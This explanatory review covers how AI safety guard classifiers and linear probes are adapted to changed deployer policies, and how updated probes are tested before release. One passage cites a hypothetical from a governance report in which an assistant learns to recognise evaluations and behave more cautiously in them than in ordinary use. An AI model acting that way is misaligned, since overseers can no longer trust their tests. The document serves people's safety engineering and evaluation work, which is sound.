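*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes RCV, a method for adapting a guard model to a deployer's policy when its developers had a different one in mind. RCV leaves the guard unchanged and trains two linear probes on its hidden states, one for exchanges the guard classified as safe and one for those it classified as unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the guard's verdict is wrong under the deployer's policy. If the estimate is above one half, RCV reverses the verdict. For example, if the guard passes a reply but the probe estimates a 70% chance that the policy forbids it, RCV blocks the reply.

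RCV needs two probes because the violations the guard misses differ from the acceptable exchanges it blocks. Suppose the guard's hidden state has one feature for promises to help with something harmful and another for fiction. The missed violations might mostly be promises, and the blocked exchanges might mostly be stories. A probe needs a large weight on promises to find the misses and a large weight on fiction to find the false alarms, so a single probe's weights would be a compromise. In the experiments, using two probes gave better agreement with the policy than using one in all 60 paired comparisons.

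RCV still needs labelled examples. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, used the written policy to label about 28,000 exchanges from two public datasets. The team used four fifths of each dataset to fit and calibrate the probes and tested them on the rest.

| Guard model and dataset | Agreement with the policy | Missed violations that RCV caught | Acceptable exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
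| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

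Agreement rose in all six cases, but in three of them the system also blocked more acceptable exchanges. Beaver's false-positive rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose to nearly five times its previous level. A deployer with mostly harmless traffic might not consider the change an improvement.

"Agreement with the policy" here means agreement with GPT-5-Nano's interpretation of it. GPT-5-Nano matched the datasets' human labels on 92.0% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% of WildGuardMix. When Sandoval and Topcu scored RCV against those human labels, accuracy rose in four cases and fell in two. The largest fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%, though the starting figure is inflated because WildGuard had trained on much of the dataset. Even so, RCV generally moved a guard's accuracy towards the judge's, whether the guard started below or above it. A deployer that uses a language model as the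 judge will therefore also transfer the judge's mistakes to the guard.

### Adding a clause

The deployer's policy in these tests included a clause that Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned to enforce. Under this clause, agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the reply contains nothing harmful. For example, a guard should flag "Sure, I can help you get into your neighbour's email. Which provider does she use?" On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two guards' recall was about 12 points lower for this clause than for the clauses they were trained on. With RCV, it came within 1.8 points of their recall for those clauses. RCV also raised recall on WildGuardMix, but a gap remained.

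Most of this gain came from catching missed violations of every kind. Suppose a guard catches 80% of violations of the old clauses and 68% of violations of the new one, and RCV recovers 80% of the misses in both groups. Recall rises to 96% for the old clauses and 93.6% for the new one, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.4, although RCV did nothing special for the new clause. Beaver's results fit this explanation. Llama Guard 3 did somewhat better on the new clause than this explanation would predict, but only on one dataset.

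Sandoval and Topcu didn't relax or reverse any rule. The clause was also part of the policy from the start, so the experiment tests whether probes can adapt a guard to a different policy, not how well they work if the policy changes later.

### Repairing the probes

In another test, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then added them to Llama Guard 3's traffic one at a time, with ten random versions of each. In each of the 100 episodes, an alarm led to an audit of 300 labelled exchanges, and the team refitted the probes. They accepted the new probes if, on 300 other exchanges, recall and the false-positive rate were within 5 points of their original values. If not, they could repeat the audit up to three times.

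The repair passed in 79 episodes, usually on the first attempt. When the audits were limited only by how much data was available, it passed in 87. But a repair could pass without improving anything. Among the 79 that passed, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points.

For one episode that never passed, the team fine-tuned the guard itself. This took about six minutes on one GPU and raised the guard's recall by 6.3 points, but it also made the guard block more exchanges that were acceptable. When the team later tested the repaired probes on 2,820 exchanges instead of 300, the probes passed without fine-tuning, so the original failure was apparently due to the small test set.

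These episodes changed the inputs but not the policy. RCV's alarm uses the probes' own estimates of how often the guard is wrong, so a pure norm change wouldn't trigger it, for the same reason it doesn't trigger other label-free monitors.

RCV also requires access to the guard's hidden states. When the probes had only Llama Guard 3's confidence score, they caught 22% of the violations it had missed on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 70% using hidden states. Probes based on words and short strings of characters caught at least 21.6 percentage points fewer than the hidden-state probes in every case. This offers some reassurance, given Wang and colleagues' finding that simple text classifiers could match probes on familiar data. A deployer whose classifier is already a linear probe probably has little reason to add RCV, because refitting the existing probe would take the same labels and about the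 same computation.

### Turning complaints into rules

*LiSA* is for deployers that have only occasional complaints to learn from. Its base guard is a general language model, either Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each day, a larger model writes broad rules based on the mistakes users reported. One rule allows people in confidential jobs to share information that is already public.

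Broad rules may not fit every case, so the system also looks for groups of similar cases with conflicting labels and writes local exceptions for them. In one group, telling someone that a friend had attended a public lecture was acceptable if the lecture was about interfaith dialogue but not if a fringe group with radical beliefs hosted it. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most relevant rules and exceptions and adds them to the guard's prompt.

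A single mistaken complaint could produce a bad rule that affects many later decisions. The system therefore ignores a broad rule until there is enough evidence for it. If s reports have confirmed the rule and c have contradicted it, the system represents the rule's unknown accuracy θ by the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

This treats every accuracy θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any reports arrive. The system then finds the value that θ has a 5% chance of being below, and uses the rule if that value is at least 0.55.

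With no contradictions, the probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lower bound

x = 0.05^(1/(s+1))

For a rule that has been right every time, the bound is 0.05^(1/2), or about 0.22, after one confirmation and 0.05^(1/21), or about 0.87, after 20. Only the second passes the threshold. Such a rule needs five confirmations to pass, since four give 0.549, just below the threshold, and five give 0.61. If one report has contradicted the rule, it needs seven.

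The bound can overstate the evidence, because the confirmations may not be about the rule's subject. In the experiments, the system grouped all of a day's reports together and credited each new rule with every report that had the label the rule recommended. A rule against sharing medical records could therefore start with credit from a complaint about salaries.

### Results with noisy complaints

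The team simulated 10 days of use on two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and 5 days on AgentHarm, which tests harmful actions by AI agents. LiSA outperformed every alternative on all three benchmarks with either guard. The table gives the final F1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged over the benchmarks and the two labels (allow and refuse). The team flipped some reported labels at random to simulate mistaken complaints.

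| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Checklist of past problems (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When reports were accurate, the local exceptions mattered more than the evidence threshold. Removing the exceptions lowered F1 to 0.931, while removing the threshold lowered it only to 0.959. The threshold was more useful when 20% of the labels were wrong; without it, F1 was 0.854. Judging each rule by its simple success rate gave an F1 of 0.883, because this method can rate a rule with one confirmation as highly as a rule with 20.

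When a norm changes, many reports contradict an old rule for the same good reason, unlike random errors. The benchmark labels stayed fixed, so these results don't show how LiSA would respond to a norm change. The formula suggests it would be slow to drop an old rule. A rule with 20 confirmations and no contradictions stays in use until the ninth contradiction. The rule on sharing public information had 170 confirmations and 2 contradictions, and would need more than 100 further contradictions to fall below the threshold. A new rule with the opposite recommendation could pass after five confirmations, and the guard's prompt might then include both rules. A deployer that knows its policy has changed should delete the old rule by hand, which is easy because the rules are in plain language.

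### Uneven gains for agents

Experience with one kind of risk doesn't always help with another. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using software tools. After each task, the system updates written safety instructions, memories and permissions. It also periodically retrains a separate guard model, so it doesn't avoid retraining altogether.

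In a stream of 1,024 tasks, 28.4% had an unsafe outcome when the instructions and the guard were both fixed. That fell to 18.0% when the instructions could change, and to 14.0% when the team also retrained the guard halfway through. The table shows the results on new scenarios, with no further updates.

| System | Unsafe outcomes, general safety | Tasks completed, general safety | Unsafe outcomes, deliberate attacks | Tasks completed, deliberate attacks |
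|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions and guard | 17% | 73% | 20% | 2% |
| Updated instructions, fixed guard | 23% | 67% | 0% | 86.5% |
| Updated instructions, guard retrained on 512 tasks | 23% | 68% | 0% | 88% |
| Updated instructions, guard retrained on all 1,024 tasks | 17% | 72% | 0% | 85% |

The updates eliminated unsafe outcomes in the attack scenarios and let the agent complete far more tasks. But they didn't help in the 100 general safety scenarios, where unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%. With so few scenarios, that rise could be due to chance. Perhaps the updates worked better against attacks because attacks resemble one another more than ordinary accidents do, so lessons from one attack apply more easily to the next.

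### Classifiers that take the policy as input

Some guard models take the deployer's written policy in the same prompt as the text to classify, so the deployer can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Zentropi's CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters, both work this way. Gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through several steps before it gives a verdict.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with Contradictory Example Training, a method meant to make it interpret policies instead of memorising one. For example, if the model sees the same post with opposite labels under two policies, it can get both right only by using the policy. The developers claim, based on their own results, that the model matches or exceeds much larger ones in seven areas, including hate speech and self-harm, and takes less than 200 milliseconds per decision.

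In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), Zentropi co-founder Dave Willner describes using the company's system to write a policy for detecting requests to undress or sexualise real people in existing photos. This took about an hour, and he reports that the resulting classifier does well on real examples from X. It does not flag requests for new images of fictional characters. A deployer using a probe would have to reread its old examples to apply that sort of distinction. Willner hadn't tested the classifier on a second dataset and expected it to be somewhat less accurate there.

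Some adjustable guards can't apply a rule that treats sexual content about real people differently from sexual content about cartoon characters. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can specify which categories of harm to check and how sensitive the check should be. A deployer could switch off the sexual content category for one customer, but that would stop the check for both kinds of content.

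A guard model may not use a policy placed in its prompt. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard model from Alibaba, keeps its own fixed list of harms even when the prompt contains a different policy. Relaxing a rule in the prompt could therefore have little effect, because the model would still flag content that its own list treats as harmful. Willner similarly complains that leading general-purpose models tend to classify content according to their own safety training.

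### How well do these models apply the rules?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside test of gpt-oss-safeguard. The team, mostly at ByteDance, used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies contain about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas about harm.

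In one conversation, a chatbot advises a user about using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to explain that this isn't legal advice. An exception waives the rule when the user is under pressure from a deadline and an editor, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. To apply the exception, a model has to detect the pressure, drop the disclaimer requirement and check whether the chatbot told the user to stop.

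The models had to list every rule the chatbot violated. They either saw the whole policy at once or judged one rule at a time, with its relevant exceptions already attached. The table gives the share of conversations in which the list was exactly right.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
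| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The models would score higher if they only had to allow or block a conversation. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 52% of the time. Some of the reference answers are probably wrong, since language models chose them by majority vote and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the ones they reviewed. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better.

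The large gpt-oss-safeguard model could usually handle a rule when someone had already worked out which exceptions applied to it, but it nearly always failed when it had to work this out from the whole policy. This weakness matters because a new norm often arrives as an exception to an existing rule. A deployer can reduce the problem by keeping policies short and putting each exception next to its rule.

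The models' mistakes were often like those of a probe that reacts to alarming words. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase seemed relevant, even though the rest of the conversation ruled them out.

Guard models seem to follow new rules better when they reason before giving a verdict. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that guard models that reason did 3–4% better on custom policies than those that don't. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 improved little on SafePyramid's separate rules but considerably on the harder levels. More reasoning also takes more time and computation.

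The best test for a norm change would show a model the same content under two policies that require opposite decisions, as *PolicyShiftGuard* does with images. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. Because such a model could reach 50% accuracy, the benchmark has a separate score for handling the reversal correctly.

### Using the policy to generate training data

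A deployer can also use a written policy to create training examples instead of putting it in the classifier's prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) take this approach. The "constitution" lists what is allowed and forbidden. A language model writes examples of both, and the developers train a classifier on them.

When a rule changes, the developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Retraining a safety probe takes little compute, but the developers still have to remove or relabel old examples that conflict with the new rule.

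With this method, the generating model interprets the policy before deployment. If the rule on undressing people has an exception for cartoons, the model has to write enough cartoon examples for the probe to learn it. Reviewers can read and correct those examples before the probe handles any live requests. gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE interpret the exception afresh for each request, so nobody can check all their interpretations in advance. But they might handle an unusual case that nobody thought to include in the probe's training data.

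### Comparing the options with a retrained probe

| Approach | What a new rule requires | Added computation per request | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained safety probe | Labelled examples and a refit | One short calculation | Training labels and the reasons recorded for them |
| RCV | Labelled examples and two new probes | A guard model and a probe | Training labels and an error estimate |
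| LiSA | Several complaints, or a rule written by hand | A language model and a search for rules | The rules and the counts for and against them |
| Policy in the prompt | An edited policy | A language model | The policy and any rule the model cites |

Editing a policy is the quickest way to respond to a new law, especially if the deployer has no examples yet, but applying the policy with a language model takes far more computation than running a probe. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, or about 36 trillion operations for a model of CoPE's size and a 2,000-token prompt. A linear probe on a 4,096-number hidden state needs about 8,000, because the chatbot has already computed the hidden state. Checking 29 rules one at a time, the method that worked best for gpt-oss-safeguard, would require 29 runs of a language model for each conversation.

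The classifier's delay may also matter. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that models slower than 100 milliseconds can't filter content in real time, but they claim only that CoPE takes less than 200. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an average of 58 milliseconds for a classifier that assigns an agent's actions to branches of an editable policy tree, and 240 for the full pipeline. An extra fifth of a second might be acceptable in a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply, but less so for an agent that needs approval for hundreds of small actions.

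A deployer could reduce computation by sending only some requests to the slower language model. Kramár and colleagues' system does this for requests with middling probe scores, but after a new prohibition the old probe would score the newly forbidden requests too low to be sent on. Selecting requests by subject would work better. A probe that detects requests to edit pictures of people stays accurate when the rule about them changes, and the language model can then apply the new rule. If 2% of 100,000 daily requests are on the subject, the language model runs 2,000 times a day instead of 100,000. Once people have checked a sample of its classifications, the deployer can also use them as labels for retraining the safety probe.

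Probes are more consistent than language models because a probe always gives the same score for the same hidden state. A language model's verdict can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a finding by Palla and colleagues that small changes in a prompt's wording led to inconsistent moderation decisions. Randomness can also make verdicts inconsistent. GPT-5-Nano's output always involves some randomness, so Sandoval and Topcu stored its labels and reused them when they reran their experiments.

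A written policy helps with auditing because users, courts and the deployer's staff can read it. Jev-Guard can trace which policy each decision used. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that saves a fixed copy of an agent's rules when they go into use. If a user appeals after the rules have changed, a reviewer can still find the ones that applied at the time. However, a model may cite the wrong rule, and SafePyramid's results suggest that it will often cite too many or too few. A probe can't cite rules, but the deployer can look up similar training examples and the reasons for their labels.

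### Interpretation remains

A person or model still has to decide what a written rule covers. For example, a ban on undressing real people in pictures leaves unclear whether it applies to a photo of a statue, or to a shop that wants to show a customer in a swimsuit. Willner acknowledges that the hard part is now drafting clear instructions that reflect what the deployer wants. He also warns that a standard such as "this feels creepy" may be too subjective for a model to apply.

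A probe has the same difficulty, because annotators had to settle the same questions when they labelled its training data. Their answers are spread across thousands of labels, so a written policy is easier to update when a deployer knows its rules have changed. A policy writer can add a sentence about swimsuits, for example, and see the effect the same afternoon.

A classifier that reads a written policy helps less when people's views change but the policy's wording doesn't. Suppose a policy forbids "insulting terms for disabled people". Some words that doctors once used as ordinary diagnoses are now insults, and others may follow. The model's understanding of "insulting" comes from its training data, so it could keep allowing a word that most people have come to find offensive. The deployer wouldn't know to edit the policy until someone noticed the problem. A replacement model could also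 interpret "insulting" differently under the same policy.

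## How should an updated probe be tested before it replaces the old one?

The deployer should run the old and new probes on the same labelled examples and release the new one only if it applies the changed rule without getting worse elsewhere. The labels have to be current, because a correct probe will fail a test based on a withdrawn rule. Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss small losses that add up over time.

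### Freeze or update?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety evaluations rely on the system staying fixed. Developers train a model, freeze it and test it, and the results stay valid until the next version. If the model keeps learning from its users, the results no longer describe the model in use. In one hypothetical scenario, a coding assistant learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. In another, the assistant learns to recognise tests and is more cautious in them than in ordinary use.

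Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue instead that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, a fixed system is not a safer alternative to one that keeps learning. Users, surroundings and goals change, so a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. Its developers can release a version and collect the data for the next within two hours. As a result, programmers accepted its suggestions 28% more often, though that measures usefulness, not safety.

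Their argument covers only systems that get reliable feedback on their performance, which a safety probe rarely does. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it shows that they found it useful, but a user can be pleased with an answer about poisons that the probe should have blocked.

I think each side is right about part of the problem. A frozen probe becomes inaccurate when the norm changes, but the probe doesn't have to learn while it is in service. The deployer can collect labels, refit the probe offline, test it and release it as a fixed version, which avoids the Oxford group's main objection. A linear probe also gives the same score to the same hidden state in a test and in live use, so it can't learn to score more strictly during tests. The remaining risk is that the test examples don't resemble live traffic.

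### What to measure

Suppose the deployer has relaxed its rule on growing cannabis at home. An acceptance test for the new probe might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Check | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in each harm category | Requests about weapons, scams or other drugs | At least 94% in every category |
| False-positive rate on each ordinary subject | Requests about gardening or medicine | At most 1% |
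| Requests that the new rule should change | How to grow cannabis in a flat | At least 95% allowed |
| Similar requests that it should leave alone | How to grow cannabis and sell it to schoolchildren | At least 95% flagged |
| Decisions that were right and became wrong | Any of the above | Reviewers read every one |

Recall needs to be measured separately for each category of harm. If 50 of 5,000 harmful test examples are about nerve agents and the new probe misses 25 that the old one caught, recall on nerve agents falls by 50 percentage points, but overall recall falls by only half a point.

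The similar requests in the fourth row show whether the probe has learned the new rule or has only become less likely to flag anything that mentions cannabis. For a new prohibition, the equivalent test would use harmless requests that resemble the banned ones, such as asking to brighten a holiday photo after a ban on undressing people in pictures.

An updated probe can have the same recall as the old one but miss different harmful requests. For example, it might catch 20 that the old probe missed and miss 20 that the old probe caught. The 20 new misses might be much more dangerous than the 20 old ones, so someone should read them.

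*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes a system in which developers write release conditions as formulas. In the condition n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01, n is the new model's accuracy and o is the old one's. The new model must be more accurate by more than 2 percentage points, and the test must measure the difference to within 1 point. Formulas can also use d, the share of predictions that differ between the two models. This is useful after a norm change because the deployer can roughly predict d. If cannabis questions make up 0.5% of traffic and the new probe changes 3% of all decisions, it has learned something besides the new rule.

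The new probe should be tested at the threshold it will use in service, on examples that weren't used to choose its weights or threshold. A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 probes that are no better than the old one, and each independently has a 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass 88% of the time. The system in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* therefore calculates how many times developers can reuse a test set before they need to refresh it.

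### Revising the test after a rule is withdrawn

The labels in an acceptance test go out of date along with the training labels. Suppose the test set has 300 drug requests labeled unacceptable, and 60 of them are about growing cannabis at home, which has since become acceptable. A new probe that correctly allows those 60 and flags the other 240 has a recall of 80% by the old labels, so it fails. The old probe flags all 300 and scores 100%. The deployer could end up rejecting every correct update and keeping the outdated probe because it scores higher.

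Reviewers should relabel the 60 requests as acceptable and keep them in the test to check whether the updated probe has learned the new rule. The deployer must then rescore the old probe with the new labels. Its recall on the remaining 240 is still 100%, but it now has 60 false positives. Without this step, the comparison would measure the two probes against different rules.

Test results, like labels, need to be marked with the policy version they are based on, because a probe with 95% recall under last year's policy can behave quite differently from one with 95% recall under this year's.

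### How many examples does the test need?

If a probe's true recall is 95%, the number of harmful examples needed to measure it to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

A deployer with ten harm categories would need 18,250 examples, or 1,825 per category, to measure each one this precisely. Some categories will never have that many. With 50 examples about nerve agents, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the test can detect a large drop but not a small one.

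Comparing the two probes takes fewer examples if both classify the same ones. Suppose the deployer tested each probe on its own random sample. One sample might happen to contain harder requests, and the deployer would need about 3,650 examples in each to measure the difference in recall to within 1 point. When both probes see the same requests, the difficulty is the same for both, and only the requests on which they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 2% of harmful requests and have similar recall, the number needed is about

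n = 1.96² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 770

Pairing doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to measure the new probe's recall. A deployer that wants to promise 94% recall still needs the larger sample, though 770 examples may be enough to show that an update hasn't lowered recall much.

The number of labels available limits any release test. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model against conditions set by its developers, and it treats labelling effort as a central problem. One way to reduce that effort is to run both probes on unlabelled traffic and ask reviewers to label only the requests on which the probes disagree. If the probes disagree on 200 of 10,000 requests, labelling those 200 is enough to calculate the exact difference in their number of mistakes across all 10,000. These labels don't reveal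 mistakes that both probes make.

### Small losses add up

Suppose an updated probe passes its test if its recall, the share of unacceptable requests it catches, is no more than 1 percentage point below the previous release's. If the first probe has 95% recall and each update loses the full point, recall falls to 83% after twelve updates, even though every update passed. The share of unacceptable requests missed more than triples, from 5% to 17%.

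Regulators of medical software face the same problem, known as bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer whose proposed updates gradually got worse. Each update lost a little sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of acceptable cases let through) and gained half as much on the other. Accuracy consistently declined when the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved model. Rules that required an update to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved model limited the decline.

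The simplest protection for a probe is a fixed minimum for each category, such as the 94% in the table. The deployer can also keep the first approved probe as a reference and require every later release to score no more than 1 point below it. The deployer should save the reference probe's decision on every test example, because a backbone update may make it impossible to run that probe again.

After a norm change, the deployer can score the reference probe's saved decisions against the new labels. The reference will do badly on requests whose labels changed, so it will be too easy to beat on them. For the subject affected by the change, the deployer needs a new reference, such as the first probe that passed a review under the new rule. The original reference still works for weapons, scams and any other subject whose labels didn't change.

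### Accepting only a measurable gain

*SHIFT-JEV* describes an automatic acceptance test for language models that choose from a list of options, for example to sort bank customers' questions by subject. When labelled data from a new source arrive, the system fine-tunes the model and tests it on 80 new examples held back from training. It counts the examples that the updated model gets right and the current one gets wrong (wins), and the reverse (losses). It then calculates the probability of getting at least that many wins if wins and losses were equally likely. The update passes if this probability is below 10% and accuracy on stored examples from earlier sources falls by no more than 5 points. Otherwise the system keeps the current model.

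With 10 wins and 4 losses, the probability is 9.0%, so the update passes this part of the test. With 12 wins and 6 losses, it is 11.9%, so the update fails. Accuracy rises by 6 examples out of 80, or 7.5 points, in both cases, but the probes disagree on more examples in the second, so chance could more easily produce the same gain.

An update with no real advantage has at most a 10% chance of passing the test. The system tests a half-trained and a fully trained version each time, so the chance that at least one of them passes wrongly is at most 20%. Both limits assume that the 80 examples are representative of the new source. Neither limit covers damage to earlier abilities, which the system checks only with a 5-point cut-off on a small sample. At the first update, that sample has 40 examples, so an update can make two more errors than the old probe and still pass this check. An update that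 actually breaks 10% of old decisions and fixes none has about a 22% chance of passing it.

The team tested the system on four successive batches of data, one of which was a control with nothing new to learn. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the system rejected the control and accepted the other three batches in all three runs. Final average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five simpler methods. Most of the improvement came from the training method, since removing replay lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while removing the acceptance test lowered it by only 1.2.

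With a 4-billion-parameter model, the test was too strict. It rejected the update for financial tweets in all three runs, even though accuracy on the 80 examples rose by 2.5 to 7.5 points. The simpler methods accepted every update and finished 0.4 to 1.4 points ahead, which could be chance. If an update does better on 10% of examples and worse on 5%, a test like this needs about 260 examples to have an 80% chance of accepting it.

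An earlier version of the system updated the model only when accuracy had fallen. It therefore never adapted to one batch where accuracy had not fallen, even though training could have improved the model considerably.

None of these tasks involved safety or reversed labels. After a norm change, a deployer could use the gain test on requests that the new rule covers, where a large improvement should be easy to confirm with 80 examples. For the rest of the traffic, the deployer should require only that the updated probe perform no worse than the old one, and should use far more than 40 examples to check this. A 5-point tolerance would also be too loose for the most dangerous categories.

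### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

Another approach is to work out in advance which weights would preserve the old decisions. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a set of weights a locally invariant domain. In practice, the set has a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and every combination within those limits meets a minimum accuracy on the old task. After training on new data, the system moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest limit.

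In the two-feature example, the unacceptable weapons request is at (2, 1), so its total is 2w₁ + w₂. If w₁ must stay between 0 and 3, and w₂ between 0.5 and 3, the lowest possible total is 0.5, which is above the probe's threshold of 0. Training on scams moved the weights to (−2, 3), and the probe missed the weapons request. Keeping the weights within these limits changes them to (0, 3), which gives the unacceptable weapons and scam requests a total of 3 each.

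Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest box that still meets the accuracy requirement, because a larger box leaves more room to learn. They calculate a worst-case score for each old example. The score is exact for a single linear layer, but in a deep network the bounds become looser with each layer, and the box may be too small to be useful.

The guarantee holds whatever the new data or training method, but its margin depends on the number of old examples. If every set of weights in the box is right on at least 95% of N examples, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy is at least

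0.95 − √(ln 20 / (2N))

With 1,000 examples, that gives 91.1%. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 15,000 examples. The examples must be independent samples of the old traffic, and the deployer must not have used them to shape the box. The guarantee does not cover accuracy on the new task.

The experiment closest to a safety probe used a linear layer on frozen embeddings from five models. The team trained each layer to detect hateful comments in one dataset, calculated a box, and then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. The method certified a meaningful minimum for balanced accuracy on the original comments, though the updated layer sometimes did slightly worse on the new ones. Balanced accuracy can stay the same when recall falls if the false-positive rate also falls, so a deployer would need separate limits for recall and the false-positive rate.

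A box can also prevent learning. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained on one pair of digits and then another averaged only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Using a few examples of the second pair to decide which weights needed room to change raised accuracy to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. A deployer facing a norm change often has some new examples that could be used in the same way.

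The deployer should not calculate the box from examples that still follow the withdrawn rule and label home growing as unacceptable, because the box would then guarantee that the probe keeps flagging many of them. A backbone update invalidates the box. A deployer that still has its test examples can get most of the benefit by testing the finished probe, which takes seconds. Using a box makes more sense if the deployer has to delete the old examples before it knows what the next update will be.

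### Trying the probe on live traffic

Before the new probe replaces the old one, the deployer can run both on live requests, using only the old probe's flags and recording what the new one would have flagged. This is called shadow running, and it adds very little computation if the new probe is linear.

Suppose the two probes disagree on 700 of 100,000 requests in a day. About 500 of these are the cannabis questions that the deployer wanted the new probe to classify differently. Reviewers can read the other 200 to see whether the new probe is correcting old mistakes or making new ones. They should also check a random sample of requests where the probes agree.

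Shadow running can't show how people respond to the new probe's decisions. If the new probe had blocked a request, the user might have rephrased it until it got through, but in a shadow run the old probe allowed the request the first time. Behdin and colleagues describe how Lyft, a ride-hailing company, tested a new system for matching drivers and passengers by alternating it with the old one in live service. A deployer could alternate the old and new probes in the same way, and reduce the risk by flagging any request about the most dangerous subjects that either probe would flag.

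The deployer should also save the old probe's weights and threshold, along with the backbone version they work with, so that it can restore the old probe if needed. If it replaced the backbone at the same time, it has to restore both. Restoring the old probe is less attractive after a new prohibition, because that probe would allow what is now forbidden. In that case, the deployer could restore it for most traffic and send requests on the forbidden subject to a language model that applies the new policy.

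To find out why a release went wrong, the deployer needs to know where the probe's training labels came from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a system learned during deployment. For a probe, the log could record who or what supplied each label, when and why, and under which policy version. If a labelling model misapplied the new rule, the deployer can then remove its labels and refit the probe. Some feedback may be deliberately false, so a user's appeal should not become a training label until someone has checked it. The acceptance test should also use labels from a different source than the training data, because if the same language model labelled both, a probe that copied its mistakes would pass.
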